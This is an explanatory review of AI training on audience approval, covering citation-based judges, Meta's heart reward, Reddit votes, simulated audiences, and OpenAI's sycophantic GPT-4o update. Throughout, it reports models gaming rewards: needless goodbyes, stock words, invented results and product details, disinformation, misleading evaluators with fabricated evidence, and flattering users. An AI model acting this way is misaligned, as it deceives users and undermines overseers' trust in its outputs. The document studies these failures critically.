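In 2021, the economists Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy compared papers' citation counts with the results of 80 replication studies, drawn from three projects covering leading journals in psychology, economics and general science. Papers that failed to replicate had received on average 16 more citations a year than papers that replicated, according to Times Higher Education. Among papers from *Nature* and *Science*, the gap was between 38 and 44 citations a year, though that range is based on only eight papers that failed to replicate and 13 that replicated.

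A likely explanation is that surprising findings attract interest and are also more likely to be false. This kind of conflict between merit and appeal can make selection by popularity worse than picking at random. A judge that reads only titles and abstracts would see the surprising claim but often not the small sample behind it.

According to *Pandora's Box*, specialists who were asked to predict which findings would replicate were good at it. People in these fields therefore had the knowledge needed to judge merit, but citation counts didn't capture it.

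The gap that Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found may not be typical. Citations are very unevenly distributed, so a few highly cited papers can greatly change an average over 80 studies. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* reports that nearly 40% of psychology articles get five or fewer citations within three years, while only 1.3% get more than 50. It also reaches a weaker conclusion about psychology, that citations don't predict replicability in either direction.

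In systems biology, which builds mathematical models of living things, reproducible models were cited more than others between 2013 and 2020. *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* found an average difference of 3.4 citations, or about 30%. Researchers may need a model to work before they can build on it, whereas they can cite a psychology experiment without repeating it. An evaluator trained on citations could therefore predict them equally well in two fields but favour reliable work in only one.

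Researchers respond only partly to failed replications. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found no change in the citation gap after the replication results came out. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023) used a larger sample of 228 psychology papers that had failed to replicate and estimated an average citation decline of 14%, which grew over time. Suppose a failed paper would otherwise have received 46 citations a year and a sound one receives 30. After a 14% decline, the failed paper still gets about 40, so an evaluator trained on this pair, labelled by yearly citations, still learns to prefer the failed paper.

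### Why train on citations anyway?

Replication is a poor source of training labels. Three large replication projects produced 80 results, while Tong and colleagues could collect 720,341 pairs without asking anyone to do extra work. A language model can learn patterns from hundreds of thousands of examples that it could not learn from 80. Replication also measures only reliability, and a sound experiment on a trivial question will replicate even if it doesn't deserve much attention.

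Citations have advantages over most kinds of audience reaction, such as clicks on a headline. Authors who cite a paper usually know the field, and they risk their own reputation when they rely on that paper. Citations also accumulate over years, which gives a community time to discover that a method works or that a result is wrong. Matching papers by field and date removes two large sources of unfairness in comparing citation counts.

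The test on papers from 2025 uses citation counts from July 2026, when the papers had been out for about seven to 19 months. That is long enough for excitement to show in the citation counts, but often too short for anyone to build on a difficult result. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some important papers get few citations at first.

These advantages make a citation forecast reasonable evidence of merit, especially for someone who has to cut 5,000 new papers to 200 before an expert reads them. But it would be a poor basis for deciding which medical finding to trust.

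### Rewarding ideas that nobody has tried

Tong and colleagues then used the smaller Scientific Judge as a reward model to train Scientific Thinker, which reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up project. For each of 4,000 papers, Scientific Thinker writes eight proposals. The judge compares each proposal with the other seven, and the proposal's reward is the proportion of those comparisons it wins. The judge's instruction is still to pick the paper with the higher citation count, assuming both were published at the same time.

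For the final test, three other language models compared pairs of proposals, one from Scientific Thinker and one from the same model before training, and voted on which would receive more citations. The larger Thinker won 81.5% of the time. Tong and colleagues report that it proposes ideas with higher potential impact, but the result shows that some language models predicted more citations for proposals written to score well with another language model that predicts citations.

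Much of the gain didn't depend on the citation data. When the researchers used a judge they hadn't trained on citations to provide the reward, the resulting Thinker still beat its untrained version 73.0% of the time.

Nobody carried out any of the proposals, but some read as if somebody had, because the prompt asks for an abstract like one in a typical academic paper and Scientific Thinker writes about experiments in the past or present tense. One abstract reports that a new training method recovers more correct answers, and another that a financial reasoning system makes fewer errors in simulated live markets. These results are invented. The three voting models had agreed with real citation counts on 84.4% of published pairs, but those abstracts normally described results that somebody had obtained. A Thinker under optimisation pressure could raise its reward by claiming better results,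 choosing a more fashionable topic or having a better idea. One of the voting models chose a proposal partly because it was "better-branded".

Tong and colleagues accept that their test may not reflect the ideas' real potential, and they suggest carrying some of them out.

### The same ideas before and after the work

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, did this with an earlier set of ideas. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them one idea, written either by a human expert or by a system based on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the work and wrote a short paper. Expert reviewers, who didn't know where the ideas came from, then rated the finished projects. Other experts had already rated the ideas on paper, so Si and colleagues could compare the scores, on a scale from 1 to 10:

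| | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure before the work and lower on every measure after it. With only 24 AI ideas and 19 human ones, the final differences aren't statistically significant when each idea counts once, but the larger fall in the AI ideas' scores is significant on all four measures.

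Many of the first reviewers had assumed the ideas would work when rating them. One wrote that a proposal would deserve acceptance anywhere if the experiments succeeded, but that this was hard to predict. Reviewers of the finished projects could see whether the method had beaten a simple alternative, and noticed missing comparisons, unsuitable measures and high computing requirements. Six AI ideas had proposed studies with human raters, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money, but leaving out those six didn't change the conclusions.

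This is a problem for merit targets as well as reaction targets. The first reviewers were experts asked to assess the ideas, not to guess their citations, and their scores were still only weakly related to the later scores. Before anyone has done the work, a judgement of an idea's merit is also partly a forecast, but of experimental results rather than people's opinions. Si and colleagues suggest training a judge of proposals on such results.

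The ideas all concerned prompting language models. They came from a model that is now old, so the gap may be smaller for newer models. The later scores are also reviewers' opinions, although of completed experiments.

### Scoring research choices by their results

If research has a measurable goal, it can be evaluated without relying on opinions. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well language models choose experiments on eight open-ended tasks in AI development, such as selecting training data. The model being tested describes an experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, the same in every run, carries it out and reports the result. The model then chooses the next experiment, and this continues until it has used 40 hours on one graphics processor or 120 hours have passed. Without the separate coding agent, a model that programs well might outscore one that chooses better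 experiments.

The final score comes from test data the model never sees. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to do the same job with the same coding agent, and used the best expert attempt on each task as the standard. If that expert needed 40 processor hours to reach a score and a model needed 20, the model counts as twice as efficient. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

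This is strong evidence of skill, because an experiment gives the same result whether or not anyone likes the idea behind it. Jaffe and Sherburn contrast their method with rankings of completed papers, including Scientific Judge, and with TASTE, an Anthropic benchmark based on the preferences of experienced AI safety researchers. In TASTE, models choose between two research proposals in each of 92 pairs. TASTE comes closer to measuring merit than citations do, but it focuses on cases where people agree, and even so, Anthropic estimates that human researchers match its labels only 77% of the time.

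TasteVal tests a narrower skill than Scientific Judge is meant to have. Jaffe and Sherburn give the model a problem, so they don't test whether it can recognise a problem worth solving. They also chose tasks with quick, clear results, but many important research questions have results that are neither quick nor clear. For those questions, other researchers' opinions may be the best evidence available for years.

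People and models can also cheat on a test that measures results. Jaffe and Sherburn checked every submission for reward hacking and discarded any that had it. The most common violation was training on data reserved for checking progress, which raises a score without improving the research. They found no such cheating in the final submissions of the leading models.

### Predicted votes presented as quality

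Developers of vote predictors face the same choice of wording as Tong and colleagues. In *The Language of Approval*, Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan (2026) studied 11 million posts from 100 Reddit communities to find which features of a post's language bring it upvotes and awards, after controlling for the author's reputation, the community and the time of posting. They then trained models to predict which posts would do well. Their summary accurately describes these models as detecting "highly-upvoted posts", but one of their research questions describes the task as discovering "high quality posts".

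Votes partly reflect good writing. A post one standard deviation more readable than average had about 40% higher odds of a high score, which would raise a 10% chance to about 13.5%. Posts full of questions had about 30% lower odds, which would reduce a 10% chance to about 7%. Toxic posts and posts with tentative language did slightly worse.

The penalty for hedging shows why it matters how a detector is labelled. Suppose two people are asked whether a supplement interacts with a medicine. One says the combination is perfectly safe, and the other says it is probably safe at low doses but the evidence is thin. If the evidence is thin, the second answer is better, but the first is written in a more popular style. A community that installs a "quality" detector trained on votes could therefore promote the first answer. If the detector were labelled "likely to be upvoted", moderators would have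 more reason to check the facts.

Goyal and colleagues hope their models can also find good posts that voters missed. This is possible for a post that was unlucky, such as one that appeared at three in the morning, but not for a kind of post that voters generally undervalue.

*Mind Your Ps and Qs* (Lambert, Mok and colleagues, 2025) presents the Positive Queue, a browser extension that brings such forecasts to Reddit's volunteer moderators. It highlights contributions that a model predicts the community will receive well, so that moderators can reward the people who wrote them. The stated goal is to help moderators discover "high-quality content". Some moderators would rather reward what the community likes than impose their own views. For them, a forecast of votes is the right tool even if the content it highlights is not described as high-quality.

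The five moderators who tried the extension combined its predictions with the votes and replies a post had received and with their own judgement. They also looked for mismatches, such as a post with a high prediction but little engagement. Such a post might be good but little seen, or its few readers might have noticed a fault that the prediction didn't reflect, so a moderator had to read it before deciding whether to reward the author.

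## Language models trained to win approval

A moderator who reads a highlighted post before rewarding its author can catch a fault that the predicted reaction didn't reflect. When predicted reactions are used as a training reward, nobody checks each reply this way, so people find out only afterwards which kinds of reply the training has made more common.

### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* describes how Meta tried training its chatbot, Meta AI, to win users' approval. Users can hold a finger on a reply and give it a heart, which they do for about one reply in 1,000. The researchers chose hearts partly because they were linked to continued use. If the share of replies a new user hearted on the first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher.

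The researchers trained a predictor, called P[Love], on a million replies to estimate the chance that a reply would get a heart. Given one reply that had received a heart and one that hadn't, it scored the hearted reply higher about 85% of the time. They also used it to score replies from ten versions of the chatbot to the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes Meta had seen in how often real users gave hearts when it tested those versions.

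They then made P[Love] a reward. They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, giving helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3 each time, and varying only the weight on hearts. Meta tested each version on at least a million prompts from users:

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that got a heart | 0.100% | 0.1097% | 0.128% |
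| Relative change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Unsafe replies to safety test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

The two versions trained on hearts received about 97 and 280 more hearts per million replies. The smaller gain is quite uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 7 to 187.

Only the differences between Bradley–Terry scores matter, so the 4% and 16% falls in helpfulness that the paper reports mean little. The score differences, 0.07 and 0.25, are easier to interpret and show a real but modest loss. If they applied to a typical pair of replies, annotators would choose the version trained without hearts about 52% of the time against the 0.1 version and 56% of the time against the 0.3 version.

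The heart-trained versions wrote more cheerfully, used more exclamation marks and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version with a weight of 0.3 also ended conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye, then did so again after each further message.

### Why an accurate forecast made a faulty reward

The forecast mostly came true. P[Love]'s average score rose by 18% and 33% for the two versions trained to earn hearts, and real hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. P[Love] was a faulty reward because Meta wanted more from its chatbot than hearts, and some of the behavior that earned them made the chatbot less useful.

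The goodbyes are a clear example of causal Goodhart. People often give a heart as they leave a conversation that went well, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. A good forecaster should use this pattern, since a farewell is evidence that the user is satisfied. But saying goodbye doesn't make anyone satisfied, and it is useless to someone who has just arrived. The test on ten earlier versions couldn't have revealed the problem, because Meta hadn't trained any of them to earn hearts, so nothing had pushed them towards unnecessary goodbyes.

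The goodbyes were the most visible fault, but they can't explain most of the extra hearts. Even if replies with an added "bye" had stayed twice as likely to get a heart, their increase from 0.72% to 2.8% of replies would have raised the heart rate by only about 2%. The rest probably came from the warmer tone. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat, where warmth may be a large part of what people want. Warmth is much less useful to someone asking whether two medicines are safe together.

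P[Love] was also poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, and the researchers concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style. Users give hearts to answers they believe are correct, so a user who doesn't know the right dose of a medicine may give a heart to a confident wrong answer as easily as to a correct one. P[Love] can therefore predict hearts very well without being able to detect mistakes.

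P[Love] also sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely give a heart to a chatbot that turns down a request. Filtering the training data helped only slightly, and the researchers relied on the separate safety reward instead. They recommend using P[Love] in release decisions only alongside checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety.

### When the forecast fails as well

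Meta's later work on AI characters failed in a different way. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters created by users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Engagement was the stated goal, so it wasn't a substitute for another one. The team measured its breadth (how regularly people used the characters) and its depth (how much they used them, if they used them at all).

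The main reward model learned from trained annotators' comparisons of how engaging replies were. The team relied less on predictors of users' behaviour, because it found this behaviour noisy even after heavy filtering. It tried predicting hearts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, written feedback, and whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. It kept only the predictors for continuing and thumbs-up, and used them to select training examples.

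Most versions raised engagement, but version 12 did not. On prompts from users, the reward model scored its replies above those of the previous version 70.7% of the time, while the figure for successful versions was usually between 50% and 65%. In a week-long test on real users, breadth rose by only 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%. An earlier warning sign was that, on prompts from internal testers, the reward model scored version 12 higher only 43.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had produced replies that the reward model couldn't score reliably.

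A live engagement test was enough to reveal the problem with version 12, because its reward model had failed to predict engagement. The same kind of test would have made the heart-trained chatbot look successful if Meta had counted only hearts.

### Reddit votes as a reward

In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) hoped to teach language models to "read the room" using Reddit votes, which depend partly on whether a comment suits the conversation. They trained a predictor on about 360,000 comments, counting a comment as rewarding if its score was at least 40% of the score of the comment it answered. They then used the predictor as a reward for six language models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters.

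They trained each model in two ways. In one, the model replied to ordinary chatbot prompts and never saw Reddit text, so Reddit could affect it only through the reward. In the other, it replied to Reddit conversations.

All six models trained on ordinary prompts did worse on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. The 7-billion-parameter Falcon model's score, for example, fell from −21.6 to −35.1 (closer to zero is better). Scott and Roberts infer that the conflict between approval and accuracy comes from the votes, not from imitating careless Reddit comments.

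This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. It reports that factuality fell in all conditions, but in the results the three Pythia models improved when trained on Reddit conversations. The experiment also doesn't include models trained equally hard on a reward unrelated to votes, which might have become less truthful too. The models' general knowledge barely fell, so the training probably hadn't just damaged them.

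Training on votes seems to have improved the models' behaviour somewhat. Of the six trained on ordinary prompts, five became less toxic. Sycophancy also fell in five of the six, although that change wasn't statistically significant. All six got better at recognising humour, but none scored above 0.53, and guessing would score 0.5 if half of the test items were jokes.

Scott and Roberts also built a better predictor of votes by adding a comment's community and time of posting as inputs. Its chance of scoring a rewarding comment above an unrewarding one rose from 75.0% to 77.2%. But a 1-billion-parameter Falcon model trained with this predictor as its reward did worse on all four measures they compared than the same model trained with the weaker predictor. Its toxicity score was 0.100, compared with 0.041 with the weaker predictor and 0.058 before training with either. A Pythia model of the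 same size did worse on two measures and better on the other two.

Two small models are weak evidence, but there is a good reason to expect this result. The community and the hour help predict how many votes a comment will get, but changing either doesn't improve the comment. A predictor that relies on them may learn less about the comment itself. They are therefore useful inputs for forecasting votes, but probably should not be inputs to a reward model.

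### Simulated customers, voters and readers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, used a simulated audience rather than records of real reactions like those Meta and Reddit had. Two 8-billion-parameter language models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news articles. GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different personalities, each of whom read two messages and chose one. El and Zou then trained the writing models on the messages that most of the audience chose. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained the models to predict the audience's comments.

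The training worked, though the gains were small. The largest was for Qwen's social media posts, which beat those of the untrained Qwen 57.5% of the time after text feedback. El and Zou then had GPT-4o check messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or articles for bad behaviour. These are the shares of messages it flagged before training and after text feedback, with the relative change in brackets:

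| Behaviour | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91% to 1.27% (+40%) | 2.28% to 2.60% (+14%) |
| Elections: populist language | 26.69% to 29.87% (+12%) | 23.02% to 24.97% (+8.5%) |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70% to 7.23% (+27%) | 5.08% to 6.41% (+26%) |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe acts | 1.60% to 1.86% (+16%) | 0.98% to 1.37% (+40%) |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66% to 4.79% (+188.6%) | 7.78% to 5.53% (−29%) |

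The relative figures make some very small changes look large. Qwen's 40% rise in misrepresentation is an increase from about 9 misleading pitches to 13. Its 188.6% rise in disinformation is more serious, from about 17 posts to 49.

"Disinformation" here means any message that GPT-4o flagged for containing a number or quantitative claim missing from the source. For example, one post said a bombing had killed 80 people when the article said at least 78. This method catches invented statistics but misses false claims that don't contain a number.

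Llama's social media posts are an exception. They became more popular with the audience while the share with invented numbers fell, to 6.64% when Llama trained only on the winning posts and to 5.53% with text feedback. This suggests that a model can win over this audience without making up figures.

The results also depended on how El and Zou described the audience. When they replaced the personalities with facts such as age, education and income, populist language and misrepresentation still increased on average. The use of invented numbers in campaign statements did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

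In 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), real people also said the trained Llama's sales pitch would make them more likely to buy the product. The choices came from only 38 people judging 49 pairs of pitches, so the result is less certain than it would be with 925 independent choices.

Neither the simulated shoppers nor the real ones had an independent description to check the pitches against. After text feedback, one pitch for a watch case praised its soft silicone, a material the original description didn't mention. To the shoppers, the invented material was another attractive feature. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrication. Customers who received a plastic case might also return it, but the training reward didn't count anything that happened after the shopper's choice.

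### Evaluators who can't check

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models trained for approval get better at hiding mistakes. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually trains a model using a reward model fitted to people's judgements. Wen and colleagues trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. The reward models for the story questions had learned from human evaluations or preferences. Wen and colleagues had too few human evaluations of programs, so they imitated a hurried evaluator by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests.

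People then judged the answers, with three minutes for each question about a story and ten for each program. They approved of the trained models' story answers 6 to 9 percentage points more often than before training, and of their programs 14 points more often, but the models were hardly more correct. When the model was trained with one of the reward models, people accepted 65.1% of its wrong story answers, up from 41.0% before training. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 points. The trained models invented supporting evidence for wrong answers and wrote programs that were harder to read.

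Later work casts doubt on the story results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut the stories so short during training that 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received the question, the possible answers and the model's argument, but none of the story. They could hardly reward correct answers, so training could improve little besides the persuasiveness of the arguments.

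Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two story experiments with the full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. It also disappeared when they kept the newer set-up but truncated the stories again, although accuracy then stayed close to chance. The missing text therefore can't fully explain the original result. They didn't repeat the study with human evaluators or rerun the programming experiment, where the code had also truncated about a third of the problems.

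According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers defended the limited information as a realistic feature of human evaluation. This defense has some merit, since people often approve answers without reading the source. But it means the experiment shows what happens when neither the model nor its reward has access to the facts, a much narrower finding than the title suggests. When both had the full story, giving correct answers was a good way to earn the reward.

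Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training for approval can mislead people. They distinguish annotators, whom a developer can instruct and give time to check, from ordinary users. They note that training on users' feedback has already caused the problem in released products. The best-known example is the 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users.

### Remedies during training

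Telling a model to be honest, the simplest remedy, wasn't enough in El and Zou's experiments. They instructed the models to stay true to the product description, the candidate's biography or the facts of the article, but training rewarded whichever message the audience chose, whether or not it followed that instruction.

Lowering the weight on reactions works better but doesn't fully solve the problem. A heart weight of 0.1 produced about 35% of the extra hearts that Meta's weight of 0.3 did, with 28% of the loss in helpfulness. It still produced 62% of the extra goodbyes, although the researchers didn't see that version repeating them.

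Meta's separate rewards for helpfulness and safety revealed the trade-off, which a single approval score would have hidden. But Meta paired each reward with its own set of prompts, so a reply could be rewarded for its heart score without the helpfulness model ever scoring it. The researchers suggest, but haven't tried, a stricter rule that would count a reply's heart score only if its helpfulness score was high enough.

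Suppose a user types "hello" and the program draws four replies, as Meta's training did:

| Reply | Helpfulness score | Chance of a heart |
|---|---|---|
| Plain greeting | 1.5 | 2% |
| Warm greeting | 1.3 | 3% |
| Short goodbye | −1.0 | 5% |
| Affectionate goodbye | −1.2 | 6% |

Choosing by hearts alone selects the affectionate goodbye. If a reply's helpfulness score must first be within 0.5 of the highest, both goodbyes are excluded and the warm greeting is chosen. Comparing replies to the same prompt makes more sense than setting one minimum score for all prompts, because Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero. The rule would still allow a friendly reply with a factual error if the helpfulness model couldn't detect it.

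Developers can also clean the reactions before training on them. *RLNVR* (Krishnan and Evans, 2025) describes a prototype that learns to write posts for the social network Bluesky. It subtracts an author's usual engagement from each post's engagement, so that an ordinary post by a famous author doesn't count as a success. The prototype earns a reward when its new posts resemble successful old ones. Because it could cheat by copying those posts, Krishnan and Evans added penalties for copying and repetition. They left a full evaluation for later.

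After version 12 failed, Nie and colleagues began treating a very high score as a warning. They now aim for each new version to beat the previous one in about 60% of the reward model's comparisons, and no more than 65%. They also track features such as length, emojis and stock phrases, in case training is rewarding style alone. The next three versions raised engagement again. The 65% limit is based largely on one failure, so other developers would need to find their own limit.

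A newer method changes the reward during training. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained one model to write stories and another to reply to counselling patients. The reward model for stories had learned from readers' preferences, and the one for counselling from those of clinical psychologists. Every five training steps, a separate language model checked 32 recent outputs for habits that the reward model seemed to favour. It could then add a penalty for one of these habits, which an LLM judge applied to all later outputs.

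Without the penalties, the reward model's scores kept rising while scores on outside tests rose and then fell. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt, and about 60% of counselling replies began with "Okay". With the penalties, the final story score on one outside test was 60.5 instead of 54.8, and the counselling score on another was 3.80 instead of 3.37. Language models also scored these tests, but a second judge also rated the counselling higher with the penalties.

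Baldo and colleagues also tried to correct the counselling reward model itself. They added about 15,000 comparisons that taught it to reject the habits they had found, then trained a new counselling model with it. The outside score still rose and fell, and most of the habits were new. The reward model's accuracy on a fixed test barely changed (78.6% compared with 78.5%).

The penalties depend on another language model detecting a habit across several outputs. "Galactic" in every story is easy to detect, but a wrong dose in one reply isn't a pattern. To catch it, the judge model would need to have learned the right dose or have a source to check, like the full stories that Chandna and colleagues restored.

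## User approval of chatbots compared with other outcomes

To find out what users' approval misses, researchers have to measure another outcome in the same people, such as what they learned or what they intend to do next. Several recent experiments do this while comparing chatbots that agree with users to ones that don't.

### Chatbots that agree and chatbots that challenge

Hall and Hart (2026) asked 438 people to choose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discuss it with one of three chatbots. The first affirmed their view of the problem, the second challenged it, and the third was a popular model with its default settings. According to *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on the experiment, people liked the affirming chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. People who talked to the challenging one wrote longer replies, explained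 their thinking in more depth and felt they had learned more. The default chatbot had much the same effects as the affirming one.

A forecast of return visits would therefore favour the affirming chatbot, while a measure of effort would favour the challenging one. Neither shows which chatbot gave better help. Feeling that you learned something is itself a reaction, and people may write at length because they are defending themselves. Lee points out that the experiment didn't test whether anyone made a better decision. It also covered only one conversation per person, and a chatbot that argues might earn more trust over several months.

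Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, came closer to measuring decisions. They first tested how often 11 leading models endorse what a user has done. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit community where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models affirmed their actions in 51% of cases on average. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, which included pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

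The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read either a reply that affirmed their actions or one that didn't. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot. The table gives the approximate effect of sycophancy in each:

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
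|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with warm or neutral replies | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, with replies presented as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Participants still rated the sycophantic replies as higher in quality, trusted the models more and were more inclined to use them again. A developer who chose between the two chatbots based on users' quality ratings would have picked the one that made people less willing to apologise.

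The first two experiments use Reddit votes as the standard of merit, which is also an audience's verdict. But the voters are strangers to the dispute and have less reason than the post's author to take the author's side. The live chats had no such verdict. Some of the 800 participants had presumably behaved well, and for them greater confidence may have been an improvement. For example, someone whose partner has been hiding debts may be right not to apologise. The live experiment shows that sycophancy changes how people judge their own conduct, but not how often it makes that judgement wrong.

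Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that any claim of harm must specify what the chatbot is being compared to. Without a chatbot, a participant might have asked a loyal friend who also took their side, or asked nobody. This is a good objection to the claim that chatbots make people worse at handling conflicts. It matters less to a developer choosing between two chatbots, because Cheng and colleagues compared chatbots with each other.

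### Pleasing people and misinforming them

In Cheng and colleagues' first experiment, the content of a chatbot's reply significantly affected people's belief that they were right and their willingness to make amends, but a warm, human-like style made no significant difference to either. A developer can't fix sycophancy by making a chatbot sound colder, and a chatbot can be friendly without being sycophantic.

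In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) report three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed four political topics with chatbots based on four language models. Participants preferred chatbots that agreed with them, but talking to one made their views more extreme. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are better than average*, people enjoyed the conversations because the chatbot validated them, while their views became more extreme because it gave them one-sided facts.

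A chatbot could therefore tell someone that their worry about crime is understandable and still give them figures that don't support their view. If the two effects are as separate as they appear, this would keep much of the enjoyment without pushing people towards more extreme views.

Asking users whether a chatbot is fair probably wouldn't help a developer find the one-sided facts. Rathje and colleagues' participants saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as biased. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophancy had a larger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. Answers to a survey question about bias are therefore another reaction target, even though the question sounds like one about merit.

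### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, after users had approved of it in tests. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI describes how this happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its models with several rewards, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. For this update it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and gave it more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because they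 sometimes favour agreeable answers.

A small calculation shows how an added reward can have this effect. Suppose a user plans to leave a steady job to sell novelty candles, and the total reward is a weighted average of the main reward and a thumbs-up score. The numbers are invented:

| Reply | Main reward | Thumbs-up score | Total if thumbs have a weight of 0.2 | Total if thumbs have a weight of 0.4 |
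|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about savings and suggests starting at weekends | 7 | 3 | 6.2 | 5.4 |
| Calls the plan brave and brilliant | 5 | 8 | 5.6 | 6.2 |

The main reward is always higher for the first reply, but the second gets a higher total reward once the thumbs-up score's weight exceeds about 0.29, even if nobody decided to reward flattery.

OpenAI's tests before release didn't reveal the model's sycophancy. Its automatic evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it, though some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. Despite this, OpenAI launched the model because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

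By Sunday 27 April, staff could see from early use that the model was behaving badly. They changed its system prompt that night and began returning users to the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

OpenAI used users' reactions both to train the model and to evaluate it. Users' ratings became a reward in training, and the live trial relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model that had learned to please users was therefore likely to do well in the trial. The testers were the only check in OpenAI's account that picked up a problem, but they had no numerical result to set against the others.

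OpenAI's account is weaker evidence about the cause. OpenAI called it an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs-up reward, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery that reward produced. There was independent reason to suspect the reward. Lee cites a 2023 Anthropic study in which people, and models trained on their preferences, sometimes chose persuasive flattery over a correct answer. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* later described similar side effects from Meta's training on heart reactions. *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes the former OpenAI researcher Ryan Lowe, who thinks using thumbs-up data at all is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

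An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. It also notes that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that a single default couldn't suit them all. But letting users choose a personality wouldn't solve the problem if most chose one that agrees with them.

### Ratings before and after people act

Short-term feedback can mislead because a user rates a reply before finding out whether its advice was any good. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this timing can matter. It analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for "disempowerment potential", the risk that an exchange will leave someone with a distorted picture of reality or value judgements that aren't really their own, or lead them to act against their values.

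Severe cases were rare. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* reports distorted beliefs about reality in one conversation in 1,300 and distorted actions in one in 6,000. Severe cases were more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows how users develop emotional dependency on Claude* describes people who consulted Claude compulsively across 40 to more than 300 exchanges, including one who asked whether to shower or eat first.

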